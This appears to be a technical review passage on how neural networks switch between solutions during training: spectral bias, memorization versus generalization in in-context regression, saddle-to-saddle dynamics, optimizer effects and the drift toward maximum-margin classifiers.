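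Large eigenvalues often belong to simple functions. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues found that wide networks learn low-degree polynomials more easily than high-degree ones when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. But the order also depends on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) gives an example in which a band of higher frequencies is learned before the low ones. To predict what a kernel method learns first, one has to work out the eigenfunctions for the specific task.

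Every new component lowers the error on the training distribution, but a late component can raise the error on a probe. Suppose the target is $g + h$, where $g$ has eigenvalue 1 and $h$ has eigenvalue 0.01, and the right answer on the probe is $g$ alone. If $g$ and $h$ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 on both distributions, the training error is $e^{-2t} + e^{-0.02t}$ and the probe error is $e^{-2t} + (1 - e^{-0.01t})^2$. At times 0, 4 and 300, the training error is 2, 0.92 and 0.002, while the probe error is 1, 0.002 and 0.90. So even linear regression on fixed features can switch solutions on a probe, provided that its first solution doesn't yet fully fit the training target.

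### A task with two known solutions

Turnbull and Simon applied this idea to a problem from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). A task is a vector $\beta$ of $d$ numbers, and the training pool contains $T$ tasks, $\beta^{(1)}, \dots, \beta^{(T)}$, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each training sequence uses one task from the pool and has $L$ random inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \beta\cdot x_i + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The model receives these pairs and must predict the label of one further input, $x_{L+1}$. The inputs and noise are new in every sequence, but the tasks repeat. The probe uses new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution.

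The predictor with the lowest possible error on the training tasks is

$$f_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{t} w_t\, \beta^{(t)}\cdot x_{L+1}}{\sum_{t} w_t}, \qquad w_t = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(y_i - \beta^{(t)}\cdot x_i\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

It averages the memorized tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the context well. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression on the context,

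$$f_{\text{gen}} = x_{L+1}\cdot\bigl(XX^\top + \sigma^2 I\bigr)^{-1} X y,$$

where the columns of $X$ are $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and $y$ lists their labels. This formula does not contain the training tasks at all.

A one-dimensional case shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks $-1$ and $+1$, and write $S = \sum_i x_i y_i$ and $W = \sum_i x_i^2$. The memorizing estimate of the task is $\tanh(S/\sigma^2)$, and the ridge estimate is $S/(W + \sigma^2)$. With $W = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and noise that cancels, a new task of 0.4 gives $S = 4$. The ridge estimate is 0.36, while the memorizing estimate is 0.999, almost exactly the training task $+1$. If the true task is $+1$, the ridge estimate is 0.91 and the memorizing estimate is 1.00, so memorizing is more accurate on the tasks in the pool.

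The straight line in $S$ that best fits the memorizing estimate over the training sequences is a crude approximation to it. For ten inputs of variance 1, this line has slope $1/13$, close to the ridge slope of $1/11$. It does far better on the new task than the memorizing predictor, giving 0.31.

### Cutting the memorizing solution off at degree three

Turnbull and Simon studied kernels that depend only on the lengths and inner product of two sequences, each treated as a long vector. The eigenfunctions of these kernels are approximately polynomials in the sequence's entries, and lower-degree polynomials have larger eigenvalues. The derivation assumes that the kernel's weight on successive degrees falls quickly. They have no general proof, but their predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions agreed well with numerical ones for four kernels, including the NTK of a ReLU network.

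The memorizing predictor has no components of even degree. If each coordinate of $x_i$ has variance $1/d$ and $\hat\mu$ is the average training task, its components up to degree three add up to approximately

$$f_3 = \Bigl[\hat\mu + \frac{d}{L+d+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - \frac{L}{d}\,\hat\mu\Bigr)\Bigr]\cdot x_{L+1}.$$

The term $\hat\mu\cdot x_{L+1}$ has degree one. The products $y_i\, x_i \cdot x_{L+1}$ have degree three and carry the information about the current task. On average $\sum_i y_i x_i$ equals $\frac{L}{d}\beta$, so the estimated task is on average

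$$\hat\mu + \frac{L}{L+d+1}(\beta - \hat\mu).$$

The estimate lies part of the way from the average training task to the true task, whether or not the true task is in the pool. For long contexts, $XX^\top$ is close to $\frac{L}{d}I$, and ridge regression reduces to nearly the same polynomial. For short contexts, the match is rough. With $L = 7$ and $d = 5$, for example, the estimate covers only 54% of the distance to the true task.

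The higher-degree components contain finer details of the pool. Cumulants describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth measures kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian distribution's cumulants beyond the second are zero, but a finite pool drawn from it has nonzero ones by chance, which shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the pool grows. In the memorizing predictor, the full third cumulant first appears at degree five and the fourth at degree seven.

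An exact version of the argument uses cumulants instead of degrees. Replacing the finite pool in the formula for $f_{\text{mem}}$ with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression adjusted for that mean and covariance. The general solution is therefore the memorizing solution without the information that distinguishes the pool from a Gaussian.

Together with spectral bias, this predicts three phases. The model first bases its predictions on the average training task. It then learns the degree-three component and generalizes to new tasks. Finally, it adds components of degree five and higher, which move its estimates toward the nearest training task.

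### Kernels and random features

Turnbull and Simon first tested the prediction with kernel regression for $d = 5$, $L = 7$ and $T = 16$. They built a special kernel for this test, without the even-degree components that the target lacks, because an ordinary kernel would need far more data. As the number of training sequences grew, the error on new tasks fell toward that of the general solution, closely matching the theory. The experiments stopped at 50,000 sequences, before the memorizing phase, so the later rise in error appears only in the theoretical curve, which runs to $10^{12}$.

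To reach the third phase, they used random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks with a frozen random first layer, so training changes only how the network combines its features. They trained one with $d = 4$, $L = 5$, $T = 8$ and 8,192 features by stochastic gradient descent, using new sequences at every step. Its error on new tasks dropped below that of the memorizing predictor between about $10^5$ and $10^6$ sequences, as the degree-three component grew. From about $10^7$ sequences, the error rose again while a degree-five component grew. This is the clearest evidence that a general solution can fade without any change in the features.

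In another run, they chose four tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of exactly zero and equal variance in every direction. With a context length of 96, the network began to generalize after about $10^6$ sequences and hadn't memorized the tasks after nearly $10^9$, though they expect it to eventually. This is only one run, but it suggests that the shape of the pool matters more than its size.

### Transformers without a fourth cumulant

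Transformers can change their features, so the theory does not cover them directly. Turnbull and Simon tested its main prediction on 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks, $d = 8$ and $L = 16$. They trained with Adam for 300,000 steps, without weight decay. The pools all had zero mean and the same covariance but differed in their higher cumulants.

With an ordinary random pool, the transformer approached ridge regression and later memorized the tasks. Memorization began later when the pool's fourth cumulant was scaled to 0.3 times its starting value. When the fourth cumulant was almost entirely removed, the transformer generalized throughout the run. The lowest possible training error differed too little between the pools to explain such different delays.

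The two modified pools contain each task together with its negative, which also removes the third cumulant, so comparing them with the ordinary pool doesn't fully isolate the effect of the fourth. The difference between the two modified pools is better evidence for the fourth cumulant's role. However, the experiment measured only the transformers' prediction errors, so it doesn't show that they learn polynomials of increasing degree.

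### Why the general solution fades

Ridge regression has a higher error on the training tasks than the memorizing predictor, and further training cannot remove that difference. By the test from the first section, the late switch in these experiments is therefore ordinary loss reduction, and the training data allow two solutions only in a loose sense.

Spectral bias explains why the general solution appears. If all the eigenvalues were equal, every component would grow at the same rate, and the model would pass through scaled-down copies of the memorizing predictor, never through ridge regression. The spread of the eigenvalues also determines how long the general solution lasts. Spectral bias therefore sets the order and timing of the two solutions, but the model moves toward memorization because that lowers the training loss.

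The experiments show that fading needs no explicit regularizer, since the transformers were trained without weight decay, but they don't establish that implicit biases alone cause it. Weight decay seems to protect the general solution here. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained with more weight decay generalized from fewer training tasks, although their predictions became less accurate.

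Displacement also works differently than in the previous section's polynomial problem, where the gradient removed the old linear part. In the kernel model, the degree-three component stays in place, and the later components correct its errors on the training tasks but spoil its predictions on new ones. Removing these later components from the final predictor would recover the general solution.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures simplicity differently, drawing on Bayesian statistics. In that framework, the preference between two solutions after $n$ observations depends on $n$ times the loss plus $\log n$ times a measure of complexity. A simple solution can be preferred at first, but a more accurate one is preferred once $n$ is large enough. In the paper's two-layer transformers, the estimated complexity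 of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where the general solution began to appear temporarily. This account also treats the late switch as loss reduction. However, it applies to gradient descent only by analogy, whereas spectral bias follows from the training equation of a fixed-feature model.

### When the general solution does not fade

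The strongest evidence against a pure underfitting account comes from transformers trained on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above a threshold number of tasks, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ for their main model, more training brought transformers closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing the training tasks would have given a lower loss.

They examined the timing in a smaller model, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the step at which the model was closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. On this trend, the model should turn toward memorization only about twice as late with $2^{12}$ tasks as with $2^{10}$. But with $2^{12}$ tasks it did not, even when they quadrupled the training time to two million steps. They conclude that underfitting alone does not explain the threshold.

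The trend may fail near the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to memorization grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues also lowered the learning rate toward the end of each run, which makes a late switch harder to reach. Turnbull and Simon reproduced the benefit of more tasks with random features, but they stopped each run once it came close to the predicted degree-three solution. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the general solution would have lasted.

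Limited capacity may also be the reason, since making the small transformer wider or deeper raised its threshold. Raventós and colleagues tested one version of this idea by comparing their transformers with a memorizing predictor that blurs each training task into a small Gaussian cloud. The transformers did better on new tasks even when the blur had the best possible width. This rules out one simple kind of underfitting, but not the kind Turnbull and Simon propose, which keeps the mean and covariance of the whole pool. Carroll and colleagues also saw transformers remain near ridge regression and could not determine why. If these models would never memorize however long they trained, some implicit bias or limit of the network must be preserving the first solution despite its higher loss, rather than making it fade.

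### How far the result extends

The theory covers only in-context linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that general solutions in other settings are also low-degree parts of memorizing ones, but they have not shown this. They also offer underfitting as an explanation of the fading first seen with handwritten characters. That explanation would work there only if copying leaves some loss that recall can remove, which Singh and colleagues suspect it does.

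Other researchers explain similar switches by competition between separate circuits, or groups of connected components in the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces two such circuits in transformers that predict sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them, while the memorizing circuit identifies which training process produced the sequence. In this account, the memorizing circuit is a different mechanism, not a more complete version of the general one, although the training loss still falls when it takes over.

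## Intermediate solutions of networks that start from small weights

In the fixed-feature models of the previous section, the initial features determined what a network learned first. A network whose weights start very small, the opposite extreme from the lazy regime, starts with almost no features and must learn them, often in stages. The training loss stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and then stays flat again. On each plateau the network has a simple solution that fits part of the data. That solution later fades if the next stage replaces it rather than building on it.

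### Why the loss stops falling

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises or stays level in others. Gradient flow never moves if it starts exactly at a saddle, and it takes a long time to leave if it starts nearby.

In a network with two or more layers, the point where all the weights are zero is normally a saddle. The smallest example is $f(x) = vux$, with one weight per layer. Suppose the input has variance 1 and the right value of the product $uv$ is $s$. Under the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(s - uv)^2$, gradient flow gives

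$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(s - uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s - uv).$$

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so two tiny weights hardly move. If they start equal, they stay equal, and the effective strength $a = uv$ follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

While $a$ is small, it grows like $e^{2st}$. This growth is fast in relative terms, but going from 0.000001 to 0.001 barely changes the loss. The loss drops only when $a$ comes close to $s$, and then the growth stops. A one-layer model would instead follow $da/dt = s - a$, so $a$ would grow fastest at the start and the loss would have no plateau.

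### Two modes, learned one after the other

A two-layer linear network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices. Any matrix is a sum of modes, each of which detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. The strength of a mode is its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

Suppose the network has to multiply its first input by 3 and its second by 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The target then has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1. If the initial weights line up with these modes, each mode follows the equation above with its own $s$, whatever the other does. The solution is

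$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/a(0)},$$

and it reaches half its final strength at about $t = \ln(s/a(0))/(2s)$. With $a(0) = 10^{-6}$, the strong mode gets there near $t = 2.5$ and the weak one near $t = 6.9$.

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 6.9 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
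| 10 | 3.00 | 0.998 | 0.00 |

Around $t = 4$, the network multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by nearly 0. This rank-one solution is close to another saddle, because the weak mode would never grow if it were exactly zero. Smaller initial weights make the solution last longer. Starting from $a(0) = 10^{-12}$, the two modes reach half strength at $t = 4.8$ and $t = 13.8$, which roughly doubles the gap between them.

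In the two-layer network, this order comes from how strongly each input pattern predicts its output. Spectral bias can't account for it. A one-layer linear model trained on the same data has a kernel with the same eigenvalue for both inputs, so its two modes would always be in the ratio 3 to 1.

### From one solvable case to a general pattern

This calculation follows *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which solves the equation for any number of modes. The time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. Random initial weights don't line up with the modes, so the modes compete at first, but this caused only a modest delay in simulations from small random weights. A network with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, followed similar curves on the same task, though Saxe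 and colleagues expected this agreement to depend on the task.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) dropped the special starting point and allowed more layers and other convex losses. They proved that as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow leaves the saddle at the origin along the path of a network with one unit per layer, and approaches a rank-one saddle. For networks with more than three layers, they could guarantee this only with probability at least one half. They conjecture that training then visits saddles of rank two, three and so on, stopping at the lowest rank that fits the data. The proof doesn't extend to these later saddles, because gradient flow might approach one from a direction that keeps it from leaving in the expected way.

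Deeper networks stay on the first plateau much longer. If $w_0$ is the size of the initial weights, a two-layer network escapes in a time of order $\ln(1/w_0)$, and one with $L > 2$ layers in a time of order $w_0^{-(L-2)}$. Halving the initial weights of a four-layer network therefore quadruples the wait. The longer wait comes with a bias toward low-rank solutions. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to fill in a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. Networks in the lazy regime did no better than predicting zero everywhere, while the test error of networks that started from small weights approached zero.

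*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole training path for linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_j = u_j v_j$. This model behaves like the earlier one with $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, the product model jumps from saddle to saddle, and at each one it has the best fit that uses only some of the coefficients. A short algorithm computes every saddle and jump time. The product model ends at the same sparse fit that the earlier model approaches, which has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

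When the target is nonlinear, learning one part of it can make the next part quicker to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a target that depends on only a few of its $d$ inputs. Roughly, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once. With inputs of $\pm 1$, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1, because each term adds one input to those already found, while $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has leap 3. They conjecture that training time grows like $d$ to the power of the leap, or $d^2$ if the leap is smaller than 2, and prove a version of this for certain two-layer networks. With $d = 100$, this means roughly ten thousand steps for the first function and a million for the second.

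### Effective units and the paths between saddles

These results use different measures of simplicity: rank, nonzero coefficients, relevant inputs. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a single measure, the number of units that a network effectively uses. They write a layer as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \phi(x; u_i)\, v_i,$$

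where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit $i$. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image), or an attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side).

The saddles come from the solutions of narrower networks. If a network with one unit is trained until its gradient is zero, we can add a copy of that unit and split the outgoing weight between the two. The output stays the same and the gradient is still zero. The same is true of adding a unit with zero weights, if such a unit contributes nothing. So the best solution of a narrow network, even one with a large error, is also a point of zero gradient in every wider network. Under mild conditions, that point is a saddle of the wider network.

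Invariant manifolds connect these saddles. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once inside. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so they act as one neuron. In ReLU networks, neurons whose weights are proportional also keep them proportional. On such a manifold, a network with 100 neurons can behave like one with two. A typical stage of training begins near a saddle with $h$ effective units, runs close to a manifold with $h + 1$, and ends near the best solution on that manifold.

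Zhang and colleagues identify two separate causes that keep the network close to the manifold while it leaves the saddle. In linear networks, including convolutional ones, the cause is the data. All units grow together, but fastest along the strongest mode. In the worked example, the weak mode has grown only to about 0.00014 when the strong mode reaches half strength. The weights of all the units then point in almost the same direction, so they form low-rank matrices.

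In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, differences in initialization cause one head to become active while the others remain near zero, which makes the weights sparse, not low-rank. A head's output depends on the product of its key and query weights, which determine which inputs it attends to, so near zero, larger weights grow proportionally faster. In the simplest equation of this kind, $dv/dt = v^2$, if two heads start at 0.010 and 0.005, the second is still below 0.010 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at two to one.

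Simulations confirmed the predictions that follow from separating the two causes. When all modes had equal strength, linear networks lost every plateau except the first, but linear attention kept its plateaus. Adding units made little difference to linear networks, whereas adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together.

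The framework also shows that stages don't require small weights. Linear networks that started with large weights of nearly low rank, close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle, reduced the loss quickly at first and then went through plateaus. Large random weights in all directions are almost never near such a manifold, so networks that start from them generally skip the stages. Small weights don't guarantee stages either. A tanh network develops rank-one weights early because tanh is nearly linear near zero, but these weights don't form an invariant manifold for tanh units, so they don't guide training toward the next saddle.

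The results about resting points and manifolds cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks with simple polynomial units. Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations to study this movement in deep networks.

### Deep ReLU networks

ReLU networks are harder to analyse near zero because the ReLU has a kink there. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how the weights first escape from the origin. While the weights are tiny, their direction settles before their size grows much, and some directions lead to a faster escape than others. Bantzis et al. prove that in the fastest direction, deeper layers are closer to rank one, with the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ exceeding the others by a factor of order $\ell^{1/4}$ or more.

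Early layers can have a rank above one. For eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with alternating labels, the fastest escape with rank-one weights in a three-layer network has speed 0.414, while an escape with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. Wider networks escaped this second way more often. The first solution of a deep ReLU network therefore isn't always the simplest function the network could represent.

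In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, the loss showed two plateaus. After the first escape, one singular value dominated every layer, and a second large one appeared toward the end of training. Bantzis and colleagues only conjecture that such networks continue from saddle to saddle. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) analyze part of the move to the next saddle. They prove that when a homogeneous network is near a saddle where some neurons have zero weights, those neurons' weights stay small for a long time while their direction settles. In their experiments, gradient descent then activated new neurons and approached another saddle.

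### Adding to a solution or displacing it

In the two-mode example, the second stage adds to the first solution and leaves it intact. The strength of the strong mode only rises toward 3. Given the input $(1, 0)$, the network outputs $(3, 0)$ at both $t = 4$ and $t = 10$. Only its response to the second input changes. Learning in stages can therefore satisfy the conditions of an early preference, a continued pull and enough time without displacing anything. As in the kernel model, the added mode could still spoil the answers on some probe, but the rank-one component would remain.

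A network with too little capacity for every mode can lose the first one it learns. Suppose the network has only one hidden unit, so it can hold only one mode, and its weights start almost entirely along the weak mode. It first learns the weak mode, which reduces the loss from 5 to 4.5. Saxe and colleagues show that the only stable solution keeps the strongest modes that fit, so this first solution is a saddle. The unit then turns toward the strong mode, and the loss falls to 0.5 while the network loses the weak mode completely. This displacement requires an unusual start. If the weights along the weak mode begin at 0.001, those along the strong mode must begin well below 0.000000001, or the network learns the strong mode first.

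Correlated inputs can also displace an earlier solution, even when the network has room for both parts. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two coefficients whose correct values are $(-0.2, 2)$. The matrix of inner products between the two input features is

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(The paper prints $-0.2$ as the last entry, but only 0.1 gives the saddles it lists.) If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and time is measured in units of $\ln(1/w_0)$, their algorithm gives the following stages.

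| Starts at | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6.7 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| 23.3 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The first coefficient becomes nonzero, returns to zero, and then becomes nonzero again with the opposite sign. On a probe that contains only the first feature, the prediction goes from positive to zero to negative.

The first feature initially substitutes for the second. The second feature explains most of the target, but its values are small, so its coefficient grows slowly. The first feature has larger values and correlates with the second, so training gives it a positive coefficient, although the correct coefficient is negative. This substitution is no longer necessary once the second coefficient rises from near zero.

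The third stage is long because the first coefficient can't switch directly from positive to negative. For each coefficient, the algorithm keeps a running total of the downhill gradient. A coefficient can be positive only when its total is at $+1$ and negative only when it is at $-1$, and it is zero in between. When the second coefficient switches on, the first one's total is at $+1$ and has to move to $-1$ at a rate of 0.12, which takes 16.7 units of time. In the network itself, the two weights behind the coefficient have to shrink almost to zero and grow again with opposite signs.

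Correlation alone doesn't produce this reversal. When two features have equal variance, the coefficient with the larger correct value always switches on first, has the right sign, and stays on, however strong the correlation. The reversal in the example also needs the difference in scale, which makes the model learn the less useful feature first. Pesme and Flammarion prove a broader result for targets with few nonzero coefficients. If the features in every small group are nearly uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the correct coefficients differ enough in size, the model learns the coefficients one at a time, largest first, and never switches one off. The condition is strict, requiring a correlation below about 0.03 for two features with coefficients 3 and 1.

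When examples are few, chance correlations can be enough to make a coefficient switch on and later off. This happened in a run with seven independent features and only five examples. The run fits the definition of an implicit bias better than the two-coefficient example does. In that example, only one set of coefficients brings the loss to zero, so keeping the first solution would have left an error. In the run, many sets fit the data exactly, including some that keep the early coefficient at its early value. The remaining error made the coefficients change, but this one switched off because of the bias toward a small sum of absolute coefficients. The run started from weights of size $10^{-120}$, far smaller than anything used in practice, to make the stages sharp.

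A related result suggests that gradient descent tends to preserve an earlier solution if its parts are still useful. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start the same kind of model from the coefficients of an earlier task. The resulting implicit bias does not penalize an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign, whatever its size, but penalizes a new coefficient by its absolute value. With enough data and strong enough signals, training keeps the inherited coefficients that have the right sign, corrects those with the wrong sign, and finds the missing ones before it adds any irrelevant ones.

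For nonlinear networks, the question remains open. The theory of effective units predicts that their number grows, but it doesn't imply that the old units stay fixed while a new one develops. A ReLU network that goes from one kink to two can also move the first kink. The MNIST measurements have the same limitation, since a second large singular value can appear whether or not the first component changes.

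### Optimizers that skip the stages

All these results assume gradient descent or its continuous limit, and another optimizer can remove the stages. Muon, which developers have used to train language models such as DeepSeek-V4, splits the update of each weight matrix into modes and sets all their strengths to approximately 1, so weak and strong patterns in the gradient produce steps of about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which sets the strengths to exactly 1 and has no momentum.

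With spectral updates, the weights in both layers of the two-mode example grow at a constant rate of 1, so each effective strength follows $a = t^2$ until it reaches its target. The weak mode reaches its target of 1 at $t = 1$, when the strong mode also has strength 1, and the strong mode reaches its target of 3 at about $t = 1.7$. The network never comes near the rank-one solution that multiplies the first input by 3 and ignores the second. Under similar assumptions about the starting weights, Dragutinović and colleagues prove that spectral updates also make linear attention learn all its heads together rather than one by one.

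Without the stages, no early low-rank solution forms for later training to displace, but the network may generalize worse. In one experiment, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared a hidden layer, and training used only some of the pairings. Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank four that also worked for the unseen pairings. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairings equally well but memorized them separately.

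A small transformer gave a similar result with the full Muon optimizer. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly on steps of −2. These tasks are small, and the researchers designed them so that shared structure would matter. With shortcut features, either optimizer could do better, depending on the shortcut's strength. In further experiments, presenting the data in a planned order didn't help Muon generalize, but making the weights learn in a planned order did, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters.

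## The slow drift toward the maximum-margin solution

A classifier trained with cross-entropy on separable data keeps changing after its last training error, unlike the regression networks of the previous section, which stop once they fit their targets. Theorists can say quite precisely where the classifier is heading. This drift needs no penalty and no remaining mistakes, so it's the purest example of a late implicit bias, but it is too slow to be a strong explanation of solution switches.

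### Why the weights grow while their direction settles

Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, and multiply each input by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. Every resulting vector $x_i$ should then get a positive score $w\cdot x_i$. The exponential loss of an example is $e^{-w\cdot x_i}$. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is almost the same once the score is large, and losses of this kind are called exponential-tailed. Under gradient flow on the summed exponential loss,

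$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_i e^{-w\cdot x_i}\, x_i.$$

If the data are separable, some vector $v$ gives every example a positive score. The product $v\cdot dw/dt$ is then a sum of positive terms, so the gradient isn't zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero, which here requires the weights to grow without limit.

The direction settles because each example pulls on the weights with strength $e^{-w\cdot x_i}$. An example with score 10 pulls about 7 times as hard as one with score 12. If the weights double, the scores become 20 and 24, and the first example pulls about 55 times as hard. Eventually only the examples with the lowest scores, called the support vectors, matter. The weights end up pointing along a combination of them with no negative coefficients, which is the condition that characterizes the maximum-margin classifier.

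Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, made the argument rigorous. They proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size follows

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The vector $\hat w$ points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The $\log t$ growth occurs because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, and a quantity that obeys $dg/dt = e^{-g}$ grows like $\log t$.

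The starting point and everything the classifier learned early on affect only $\rho(t)$. Their influence on the direction therefore disappears eventually, unlike in regression with squared loss, where the starting point determines the final fit. But this influence usually shrinks only like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights make the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. A solution can therefore appear to be fading when measured by loss while its accuracy is still improving.

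### A problem with ten training points

A small example shows how slow the drift can be. After multiplication by their labels, nine training points lie at $(1, 0)$ and one lies at $(0, 1)$. With the exponential loss averaged over the points, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 0.9\,e^{-w_1}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 0.1\,e^{-w_2}.$$

Starting from zero, the solution is

$$w_1 = \log(1 + 0.9t), \qquad w_2 = \log(1 + 0.1t).$$

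| Time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_2/w_1$ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10$ | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| $10^3$ | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| $10^6$ | 13.7 | 11.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 27.5 | 25.3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | $2\times10^{-12}$ |

At first all ten points contribute equally to the gradient, so the weights move toward the average point and the ratio $w_2/w_1$ is $1/9$. The maximum-margin direction is $(1, 1)$, with a margin of 0.71, because the margin depends on the worst-classified point, not on how many points of each kind there are. For large $t$, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ settles at $\log 9$, about 2.2, so the ratio approaches 1 only because both weights keep growing.

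The probe input $(-0.8, 1)$ has score $w_2 - 0.8\,w_1$, so its prediction changes from $-1$ to $+1$ when the ratio passes 0.8, near $t = 6.6\times10^4$. For the input $(-0.95, 1)$, the prediction changes near $t = 10^{19}$. In general, the ratio passes a value $r$ close to 1 at about $t = e^{2.2/(1-r)}$, so halving the remaining distance to 1 squares the time. In a run of a million time units, only the first prediction changes, although the same bias acts on both. So even when a theorem guarantees a bias's final effect, that effect may not appear within a run.

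The classifier gets all ten training points right from the start, so the drift can't be seen in training accuracy. The drift also meets the first section's criterion for an implicit bias, because weights that kept the early direction $(9, 1)$ could match any later loss by growing. To match the loss at $t = 10^6$, they would need a norm of about 98, compared with 18 for the weights that gradient flow finds.

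### From linear classifiers to networks

For homogeneous networks, the corresponding theorem comes from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. With the exponential loss $\mathcal{L}$ summed over the examples, they define a smoothed margin,

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which approaches the ordinary margin as the weights grow. Once $\mathcal{L}$ is below 1, the network classifies every training example correctly, and from then on $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases under gradient flow. If $\hat\theta = \theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of the weights, the proof gives

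$$\frac{d \log\tilde\gamma}{d\log\|\theta\|} \;\ge\; L\,\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\log\|\theta\|}\right\|^2.$$

The weights can therefore turn only while the margin rises.

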